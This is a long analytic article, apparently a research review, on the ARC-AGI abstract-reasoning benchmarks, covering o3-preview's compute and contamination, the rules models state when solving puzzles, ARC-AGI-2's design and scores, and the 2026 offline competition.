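Compute shows how little the comparison can establish. ARC Prize's April analysis gives a cost for the medium setting only on ARC-AGI-2, where it was $2.52 a task. At the launch price of $40 per million output tokens, that buys at most 63,000 tokens. o3-preview used 335,000 per task in its cheaper run, about five times as many, which is 2.4 doublings. The value of a doubling depends on where one measures it:

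- Between its two runs, o3-preview gained 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the extra compute was worth about 4 points.
- Between low and medium effort, the released o3 gained 12 points for about twice the money. At that rate, the extra compute was worth about 29 points, more than the entire drop.

Neither rate is likely to hold over the whole range, so compute might explain a small part of the drop or all of it. The smaller model and the product tuning add more uncertainty.

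The released o3 had probably also seen some ARC material. ARC Prize considers indirect exposure likely because the puzzles are public, and OpenAI says in its safety report on the model that the training data included public information from the internet.

The April result suggests a limit on how much the ARC training helped. The released model was smaller, used less compute and had no direct training on the puzzles, but it scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o and did as well as Berman's system. If none of the other changes made the released model better at ARC, direct training accounted for at most about 23 percentage points of o3-preview's 75.7% score. The figure would be lower if the reduced size or compute hurt the released model's score, which seems very likely.

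### Answers, format and families of rules

Calling a model "tuned" or "contaminated" can mean very different things. *PotARCin* uses the example of a public training puzzle in which each row of a 3 by 3 grid has one gray cell, and that cell's position determines the color of the whole row in the output. A model could learn at least three things from this puzzle.

A model could memorize the exact output grid for a puzzle. This would help only if the same puzzle appeared in the test, which the hidden sets are meant to prevent. They are not perfectly safe, because ARC Prize had already sent the semi-private tasks to OpenAI's servers when it tested GPT-4o and o1-preview. But o3-preview's scores don't look like the result of memorized answers. The model did worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, and it needed about a thousand more attempts per puzzle to raise its score from 75.7%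 to 87.5%.

It could also learn the format. Rows of integers stand for a colored grid, 0 is usually the background, all the examples in a puzzle follow one rule, and the answer must be a complete grid. Knowing this helps with every ARC puzzle but doesn't reveal the rule for any of them. Human test takers learn the same things from a tutorial puzzle, so it's hard to object to a model learning them.

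Finally, the model could learn a family of rules, in this case that a marker's position can determine a color. A hidden puzzle might use a marker's position to choose a shape or a direction instead, and what the model had learned would help it solve that puzzle even though it had never seen it.

Learning families of rules is the hardest of these to judge. Some of it is intended, since ARC Prize says the training tasks are there to expose solvers to all the core knowledge the test requires. But a model that knows hundreds of families in detail may only have to recognize which one a task belongs to. Chollet had described this as fetching a stored procedure, and he designed ARC to require more than that.

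This kind of practice has also become much easier to get. Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand to prevent it, but other researchers have since written a generator for each public training puzzle. RE-ARC covers all 400, and ARC-GEN comes with about 250 ready-made pairs for each puzzle, or roughly 100,000 in total. OpenAI has not said whether o3-preview trained on anything similar.

### Gemini 3 and the color code

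A year after the o3 announcement, ARC Prize found a sign of such practice in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. During testing, the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the standard ARC colors for 3 and 6, but ARC Prize's harness, the software that feeds the tasks to the model, sends only integers and mentions neither ARC nor colors. The color code is arbitrary, so the model can't have worked it out from the puzzle. Picking two different colors at random from ARC's ten would match both numbers one time in 90.

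In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training and that a new form of overfitting was affecting both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A hidden test normally exposes overfitting, because an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. But if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model that has learned the public ones thoroughly will do well on both. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers were overfitting deliberately, or how much it raised scores. It also regarded the problem as a side effect of real progress, because earlier models could not adapt what they had learned even to similar tasks.

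This weakens one piece of evidence in o3-preview's favor, the small gap between its public and semi-private scores. If the two sets contain the same families of rules, a model can depend heavily on those families and still score about the same on both.

The color code shows only that Gemini had learned the format. Any program that draws ARC puzzles contains the list of colors, so a model could learn it from code without solving any puzzles. ARC Prize went further and inferred that the model had also learned the rules better than it should have. That is plausible, given how many worked solutions are online, but one line of reasoning from a later Google model is not evidence about o3-preview.

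### Testing on new puzzles

Separating the three kinds of learning would take several sets of puzzles that people find equally hard:

| Puzzles | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Public rules applied to new grids | The model had memorized answers |
| Public rules with an unfamiliar code for the colors | It depended on the format |
| New rules unlike the public ones, in the usual format | It depended on familiar families of rules |

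Ideally, the tester would give all three sets to two versions of the same model, only one of which had trained on ARC. Differences in difficulty would then affect both versions, so the sets would not need to match exactly. Only OpenAI could do this for o3-preview.

Researchers can do something similar with small models. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses ARC-TGI, a collection of programs that generate puzzles from controlled families of rules, to study learning within a family. It reserves the original ARC tasks for testing whether that learning carries over, because two systems with equal accuracy may differ in how well they transfer what they know.

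Existing tests of the leading models on new puzzles don't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. The released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize had deliberately made that version harder. The same problem affects P-ARC, a set of 50 puzzles made by hand for *PotARCin* in 2026. *PotARCin* asked five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to use each puzzle's rule in five ways, such as writing it as a program and repairing an example that broke it. Each model succeeded at all five on between 21% and 58% of the public training puzzles, but on only 1% to 8% of the new ones.

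Harder puzzles may explain part of this drop, which looks like severe overfitting. The team judged the new puzzles to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, and the public training set is the easiest part of ARC-AGI-1. The team did not measure how hard people find the new puzzles. Two or three colleagues tried each one, and the team kept it if at least one of them solved it. Requiring five successes also magnifies any drop. If the five results were independent, a model that passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five on 59% of puzzles, while one that passed each test half the time would do so on 3%.

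## Do the models use the abstractions the puzzles were meant to test?

The models often use the intended abstractions, but their scores are a poor measure of how often. Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, asked the released o3 and two other models to state the rule behind each answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, more than a quarter of o3's correct answers relied on a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples. Given pictures instead, o3 often stated the intended rule but still produced the wrong grid.

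Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular test, from competence, which is the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure. A child may fail a multiplication exam by misreading the questions despite knowing how to multiply, or pass it by memorizing the answers without knowing how. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, describes two opposite mistakes in judging AI models. People may infer human-like abilities too readily from a good result, or dismiss an ability because the model doesn't show it in a human way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that anyone who blames a failure on something other than competence needs separate evidence for it, because the same excuse could otherwise explain away any bad result.

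### Sixteen simple concepts

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, the set of easier puzzles that Mitchell and her collaborators had earlier used to test Wind's program. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each of its 160 puzzles has three test grids, and the team counts each grid as a separate task, for a total of 480.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* explains why each concept needs many puzzles. A solver that gets one counting puzzle right may have used a trick unrelated to counting, but solving ten varied ones that way is much harder. The puzzles about sameness, for example, look quite different. One requires keeping only the objects that have the same shape, and another only the lines that point in the same direction. In a third, a gray line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they match but only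 the left half if they don't.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

The three models were o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each had one attempt at each task and had to return a rule in plain English together with the output grid. The team gave them the puzzles as rows of integers or as pictures, with or without the ability to write and run Python. These are the shares of correct grids at medium reasoning effort:

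| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

Claude lost some points because it often wrote its grids with extra brackets or commas. Accepting those grids would raise its score from 60.2% to 72.5%.

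Members of the team then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it fitted the examples and used the concept the designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. This took some judgment, and when four of them independently labeled the same 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

### Sorting shapes by color number

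In one puzzle, several colored shapes lie one above another, and the solver has to remove the top one and the bottom one. A person stated the rule almost exactly that way, and so did Claude. Gemini's rule was to find all the connected shapes, sort them by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes their color, and remove the first two.

An invented puzzle shows how such a rule can fit the examples. Suppose every grid has three bars of equal size, so that only the color numbers matter:

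| Grid | Color numbers, top to bottom | Removing top and bottom leaves | Removing the two lowest numbers leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1, 8, 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Example 2 | 2, 7, 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Test | 6, 2, 4 | 2 | 6 |

Both rules explain both examples, but only one gives the right answer on the test grid. On the real puzzle, Gemini's rule also fitted every example and produced a wrong grid. Nobody looking at the picture would think of this rule, because red and yellow have no natural order. The order exists only in the text version, where red happens to be written as 2 and yellow as 4.

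Sometimes a rule of this kind gives the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a single row of colors and the output is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to list the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. The rule matched the examples and gave the correct output for the test grid, so it counts as a success in the score.

### Why the score errs in both directions

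The team's detailed results for rules come from the setting with Python. The last column of this table adds the intended rules that came with correct grids to those that came with wrong ones.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified | Intended rule, all 480 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% | 57.3% |
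| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 57.5% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini, pictures | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 23.5% |
| Claude, pictures | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% | 14.4% |
| People, pictures | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% | at least 54% |

On text, o3 got 363 of the 480 grids right but stated the intended rule for only about 275 tasks. About 99 of its correct grids came with some other rule, and in those cases the score overstates how well o3 grasped the concepts. Gemini's results look similar. Claude's differ because it also stated the intended rule for many tasks whose grids it got wrong, which roughly offsets the correct grids for which it stated some other rule. o3 scored 20 points higher than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule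 equally often.

When given the tasks as pictures, o3 got 140 grids right and stated the intended rule for 192 tasks. It often found the rule but failed to apply it, for example by producing a grid of the wrong size. The team found signs of misreading in about half of o3's answers to pictures and more than three quarters of Gemini's. Python probably helped o3 so much because it let o3 use image-processing software to read the grid.

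The comparison with people is less certain than it looks. About 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% for o3. But the team couldn't classify another 19% of people's rules, mostly because they were missing or unclear. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%. The earlier study also didn't collect rules from people who got the grid wrong. People saw only pictures, so they had no color numbers to sort, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if they worked from the integers. Beger and colleagues reply that the text format is the right one for checking whether models reason with human-like abstractions, because observers have used scores on it to argue that they do.

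The rule a model states may also not be how it found its answer. o3's rule matched its grid in 98% of the text cases, but the models' rules varied between attempts. When the team ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule got the same label all three times on only about 55% of them. Across the four text settings the team tried with o3, it stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the tasks, so it could usually find the intended idea, but not reliably.

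### Replacing the numbers with symbols

If models rely on the number code, changing the code should lower their scores. Beger and colleagues tested this on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, and changed nothing else. In two runs, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% with digits but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols.

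The team takes the drop of about 14 points as a sign of overfitting to the usual code, and calls the experiment preliminary. The model may also split strings of punctuation marks into tokens less neatly than strings of digits, which could explain part of the drop. GPT-5.2 still solved about two thirds of the puzzles in a code it had probably never seen used for them, which it could not have done by recognizing familiar strings of digits.

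*PotARCin*, which tested other models from 2026 on five uses of each rule, found a different weakness. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle's rule but made a mistake in another use of the same rule, such as judging whether a new pair of grids followed it. In about four out of five such cases on the public training puzzles, the mistake contradicted the model's own program, so the model wasn't consistently applying one slightly wrong idea. But each question came in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program.

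### Ten test grids for each rule

One or three test grids give little evidence of whether a solver has the right rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. The program combines a scene, a way of selecting objects and an operation on them. The scene might be a yellow rectangle with red markers around it, the selection "objects inside the rectangle" and the operation "color them green". Changing the selection to "objects above" a reference object turns an inside-and-outside puzzle into an above-and-below one.

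The team made 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each concept, and checked them all by hand. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids. The team tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right but solved all ten grids for only 23.2% of the puzzles. It did well on finding the center of something (83%) but much worse on counting (33%) and on judging whether things are the same or different (36%).

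Qwen solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on under 24%, so on about 70% it solved some grids and missed others. If it had understood each rule either completely or not at all, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles and none on the rest. It may have found a partly right rule or a shortcut that works on some grids, and it may also have made slips. A model that always finds the right rule but makes a mistake on one grid in ten would solve all ten only 35% of the time, because 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35. Qwen also answered each test grid separately, so it had to infer the rule ten times, while a person could work it out once and reuse it. Its low rate of solving all ten grids is therefore good evidence that it is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it doesn't understand the rules.

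Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The team recorded these numbers at the end of the third example, when the text so far contains everything needed to infer the rule. They then checked how often a puzzle's numbers were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of a puzzle with a different one. This would happen half the time by chance, and it happened 73% of the time in Qwen's middle layers. Grouping the puzzles by ConceptARC's own concepts instead gave 64.5%.

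Puzzles with the same operation might simply look alike, so the team repeated the comparison using only puzzles closely matched in features such as grid size and colors. The figure fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. A comparison based on visual features alone reached 60%.

The team reads this partly in the models' favor. Puzzles about moving objects produce similar internal numbers in the model even when the scenes, rules and ConceptARC categories differ, which suggests that the model represents something general about moving things. That is an abstraction, though ConceptARC doesn't group its puzzles by "move" or "recolor". The team also warns that the evidence is only correlational, since nobody has altered these numbers to see whether the model's answers change.

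Another of the paper's results is a reason for caution, because a model can evidently sort puzzles by operation without being able to solve them. The team trained VARC, a small network with 18 million parameters, from scratch on the examples in the new puzzles. Its internal grouping by operation was even clearer than Qwen's, at 86%, but it got only 17.6% of the test grids right.

### Was the problem reading the grids?

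Mikel Bober-Irizar, who had studied Wind's program and other ARC solvers, suspected that the puzzles were testing perception rather than reasoning. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, he took 39 public puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved on its first try and enlarged them by turning each cell into a two-by-two block. The rules stayed essentially the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles.

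Some drop was likely because he had selected puzzles the model had just solved, and models don't always solve the same puzzle twice, but this effect should be small. When he retested o1-mini on 57 puzzles it had solved for ARC Prize, it solved these 39, or 68%, again. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 on another try.

Bober-Irizar also compared success rates with puzzle size. Models before o3 mostly failed once a puzzle's example grids contained more than about 512 cells in total, while o3-preview handled up to about 4,096. People's success hardly depended on size. Most ARC puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle puzzles that large can suddenly solve many whose rules it might already have been able to work out. He concluded that ARC had probably understated how well the earlier models reasoned, and may have overstated how much better o3 was.

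"Perception" is a slightly misleading word for what he measured, because an enlarged puzzle has four times as many numbers for the model to read and usually four times as many to write correctly, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Beger and colleagues' results by concept suggest that writing matters too. When the puzzles were given as text, o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, where the answer is often a short row of cells, and people scored 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up a picture, where the solver has to reproduce nearly the whole grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

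James Betker, who worked at OpenAI but not on its reasoning models, drew a more flattering conclusion from the same difficulty. *Beating ARC the hard way*, which he wrote on the day of the o3 announcement, shows one puzzle as the model receives it. A column of 5s divides each grid down the middle, and the solver has to fold the right half onto the left. In the text, the row `0 0 0 4 5 4 4 0 0` becomes `0 0 4 4`. The fold is fairly easy to see in the colored picture, but Betker doubted that most people could find it in the numbers. He thought a good programmer would probably start by printing the grids in a more readable form. So he was more impressed that o3 had solved the puzzles as text than he would have been if it had used the pictures.

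Betker's argument is about difficulty and doesn't show which rules o3 used. The text format makes some rules harder to see, but it also includes the color numbers, which the picture doesn't show. o3 may deserve extra credit for the folding puzzle and less credit for a puzzle it solved by sorting colors.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that poor vision can hide an ability to reason. Before trying to solve a puzzle, models described each picture in words, one at a time so that the descriptions couldn't give away the rule connecting the pictures. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-style puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. In another test, about which objects make a board light up, a weak model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22% on its own and 82.5% when GPT-4o described the pictures for it. GPT-4o alone scored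 93%, so most of the gap between the two models on that test came from differences in vision.

On Mini-ARC, though, GPT-4o still failed four out of five puzzles after describing them. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors to perception as well, but they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a model that misread the grid might have failed at the reasoning even if it had read the grid correctly.

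The best format may also have changed since then. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3 a model wasted its moves when given raw integers, but finished in 6 moves when given rendered images and computed geometric relations, compared with about 10 for people.

### Does an unintended rule still count as reasoning?

A defender of the models could say that Claude was reasoning when it worked out a rule from a few examples and applied it to get the right answer, even if a person wouldn't have thought of that rule. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, makes the general argument against what it calls "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. For example, a model can add if it has learned a method that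 works for all numbers, even if children learn a different one at school. Millière and Rathkopf judge a model by whether its method is robust and general.

That seems the right standard, and some of the unintended rules may meet it. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to recolor the magenta cells that touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this as an unintended substitute for containment. But a mathematician would define being outside a closed shape in much the same way, as being able to reach the edge without crossing a boundary, and the rule should work on a wide range of grids.

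Other rules clearly fail the standard. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose color filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. This works if the shapes on top hide enough of the bottom one. But if a thin diagonal line lies across a solid, mostly visible bottom shape, the rule picks the line.

The published percentages imply that on text with Python, o3 stated an intended rule about 275 times and got the grid right in 264 of those cases, or 96%. It stated an unintended rule about 137 times and got the grid right in 76, or 55%. Gemini's figures are almost the same, 95% and 54%. Harder puzzles may produce both stranger rules and more mistakes, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. But although all the unintended rules fitted the examples, nearly half failed on the next grid. By Millière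 and Rathkopf's standard, o3 was reasoning in these cases, but often not well enough to learn what the puzzle was testing.

Three examples never determine a rule by logic alone, so a solver has to prefer some explanations to others. Chollet designed ARC assuming that solvers would prefer simple explanations in terms of objects, small numbers and basic geometry. Beger and colleagues found that people's rules used words like "shape" and "line" much more often than the models' did, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values. They accept that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. But a model meant to work alongside people and explain itself to them needs to share more of their concepts.

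None of these studies of rules and internal representations covered o3-preview. Beger and colleagues collected rules from three 2025 models and did not use o3's high reasoning setting. Mondorf and colleagues left out all the leading commercial models. *PotARCin* included some of them, but generally ran them at low reasoning effort. The strongest models of late 2026 may state the intended rule more often or find unintended rules that fail less often, and either change would raise their scores.

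## Did the harder ARC-AGI-2 reopen the gap?

ARC-AGI-2 reopened the gap for less than a year. In spring 2025, people solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-2 test grids they tried, while the best AI systems scored about 3%. By early 2026 the best commercial model had overtaken the average person. In December 2026 a system running offline on four graphics processors scored 91.25% on the private set.

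### What made the puzzles harder

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. They kept the colored grids and the two answers per test grid but changed the kind of rule behind the puzzles. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually has a single rule, such as "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine ideas, often in one of these ways:

- **Several rules at once.** In one puzzle, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the colored objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape.
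- **Steps that depend on earlier steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and each object's position depends on where the last one went.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the color of a shape's outline determines which side.
- **Symbols with a meaning.** Some colored rectangles with holes serve as a key. Each one gives the color for every shape with the same number of holes.

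Chollet and colleagues report that symbols have been a major challenge for the best AI systems. In a simplified version of one puzzle with a key, each grid contains two colored rectangles, one with one hole and one with two, and several gray shapes that the solver has to recolor.

| Grid | Rectangle with one hole | Rectangle with two holes | Gray shapes with one hole become | Gray shapes with two holes become |
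|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red | blue | red | blue |
| Example 2 | blue | green | blue | green |
| Test | green | red | green | red |

The key changes from grid to grid, so a solver that concludes from the first example that two holes mean blue will get the second example wrong. The solver has to recognize the rectangles as a key, count the holes in each rectangle and each gray shape, and give each gray shape the color of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

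That is about six steps, and Wind's 2020 program stopped at four, or about 400 million chains. Even if it had included every operation the puzzle needs, it would have had to search about 8 trillion chains to reach six steps. The redesign worked against this kind of search, and Wind's program fell from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

Small error rates also matter more when a puzzle takes more steps. If a puzzle requires placing ten objects in turn and a solver places each one correctly 95% of the time, it will get the whole puzzle right only about 60% of the time. So a low score on ARC-AGI-2 may partly reflect mistakes in applying a rule the solver has found.

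### How people did

Only two people had taken the private set of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 people in a conference room between November 2024 and May 2025. They received $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded, in a median of 2.2 minutes. Occupation, technical experience and mathematical background made no clear difference to how well people did.

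Many of those grids came from puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people had each solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. On the final set, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues aggregated the results by task. These averages are probably a little low, because skipping a puzzle after looking at it for more than five seconds counted as a failure.

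It is less clear how much harder the new puzzles are for people. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes per ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC-AGI-3* gives about five minutes, compared with about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. The 30-second figure doesn't fit well with the study by LeGris and colleagues, in which workers spent more than six minutes per attempt on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, though much of that time went into coloring cells.

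### From 3% to 90%

Almost every system that had done well on the first version did very poorly on the second. In May 2025, the released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARChitects' 2024 contest entry dropped from 56% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a system can solve a few puzzles by luck, using rules that are only partly right.

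Scores then rose quickly. These are results for commercial and open-weight models, which companies or ARC Prize run without the competition's limits on hardware:

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released o3, medium setting | spring 2025 | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
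| Gemini 3 Deep Think | early 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | July 2026 | 90.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum effort | July 2026 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), and the last two rows from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. Since the semi-private set has only 120 tasks, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points. Claude Opus 5 is therefore clearly above the human averages of 66% and 75%, but not clearly better than GPT-5.5.

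### Refinement loops

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples and uses the errors to revise it. Greenblatt's and Berman's 2024 systems had already done this with Python programs.

For his 2025 system, Berman switched to instructions in plain English. As Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, explains, the system works through up to three stages:

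1. Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, writes 30 candidate sets of instructions for the puzzle.
2. If none is perfect, the system takes the best five and has the model revise each one separately.
3. If there is still no perfect set, the system puts the five best into a single prompt, and the model writes five new sets that can combine their ideas.

The system therefore tries at most 40 sets of instructions per puzzle, while his 2024 system wrote up to about 500 programs. The newer system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). A similar system by Eric Pang, which wrote Python and saved useful pieces of code in a library for later puzzles, scored 26.0%.

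The company Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score from 31% to 54% at about 38 times the cost. The gain was about 4.4 points for each doubling of cost, whereas o3-preview had gained only 1.6 points per doubling from extra samples on ARC-AGI-1. o3-preview had less room to improve, and it made its attempts independently, so it couldn't use the errors in one attempt to improve the next.

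ARC Prize noted that the loops it had seen were specific to one kind of task, and it expected AI companies to build more general ones into their own systems. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the companies have done this, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored far above Poetiq's result.

### The offline competition

The prize competition on Kaggle is a separate test that uses the same kind of puzzle. A contestant's software has up to 12 hours to solve 240 hidden tasks, half semi-private and half private, on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors with no internet access. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the compute budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

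In 2025, 1,455 teams entered, and the best score on the private set was 24.03%, at about 20 cents a task. The winning team, NVARC, was made up of two NVIDIA researchers. According to NVIDIA, they fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters. They built on the ARChitects' version of test-time training and relied heavily on artificial puzzles. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%.

Using open models to write programs worked badly in that contest. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes about three months of work by two people that ended with a score of 1.67%.

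The 2026 results came out on December 4. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that he received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize had decided to award it to the top scorer in 2026 whatever the score, because this was ARC-AGI-2's last year as a competition. Chen would have met the original condition anyway, since his score is about 2.4 standard errors above 85%.

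### How a large model fits on four small processors

Two contestants' papers explain much of what changed between 2025 and 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Several agents, each with its own workspace, write and test programs for the puzzle's rule. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The method is close to the one Greenblatt used with GPT-4o in 2024, but the model is much stronger.

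The model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which anyone can download. Frieder gives its size as 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it would take up 352 gigabytes, but the four processors have 96 gigabytes in total. At three bits per parameter, it would take up about 66 gigabytes.

Most of its parameters are in "experts", small networks within each layer. Only a few experts process any given token, so a developer can remove the least useful ones and lose relatively little. Frieder removed some experts and stored the others at three bits per parameter, then trained the compressed model to recover some of what it had lost.

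Time is just as scarce as memory. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, estimate that the 240 tasks contain about 340 test grids. A smaller model they used, Qwen3.8-27B, writes about 490 tokens a second on the competition's machine:

- 490 tokens × 43,200 seconds ≈ 21 million tokens
- 21 million tokens ÷ 340 grids ≈ 62,000 tokens per grid

o3-preview had used about 55,800 tokens per attempt. An offline system with this model can therefore afford roughly one attempt of that length per grid, and certainly not 1,024.

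Nguyen and Trinh raised this model's score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by using the time better. Their software stops the model's reasoning at a limit so that one difficult puzzle can't use up the time for several others. It gives every grid one long attempt before giving any grid a second. After each answer, the model also writes a Python program for the rule, and the software runs it on the examples. If the program reproduces them all, its output can serve as the second answer. The final score was about the same as the 42.4% that ARC Prize had measured for the original model with no time limit, at 45 cents a task.

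They then switched to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and reduced it from 512 experts per layer to 296. This freed memory for working on more puzzles at once, and the model scored 56.67% with a tool for checking programs. Frieder's system used the same open model and scored about 30 points higher, which shows how much a result can depend on the software and training around a model. Frieder attributes that higher score to many complementary choices.

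In its review of the 2025 results, ARC Prize had said that high accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but that achieving it efficiently still required new science. Frieder's result makes the claim about efficiency look doubtful, because the system passed 85% on the semi-private tasks within the competition's limits by using a better open model and a lot of engineering.

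### Small networks trained from scratch

Other researchers avoided large language models. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million parameters and was never trained on ordinary text. It runs a refinement loop inside a single network, starting with a draft answer and a hidden set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, uses the result to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper competition.

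Later versions improved modestly. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a simplified design scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. It also cites 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for URM, a network with twice as many blocks and twice as much training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small network, which scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card.

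Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard in 2026. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, scored slightly higher, at 37.6%. The network's score was about 12 points above NVARC's winning score, although NVARC's was on the private set.

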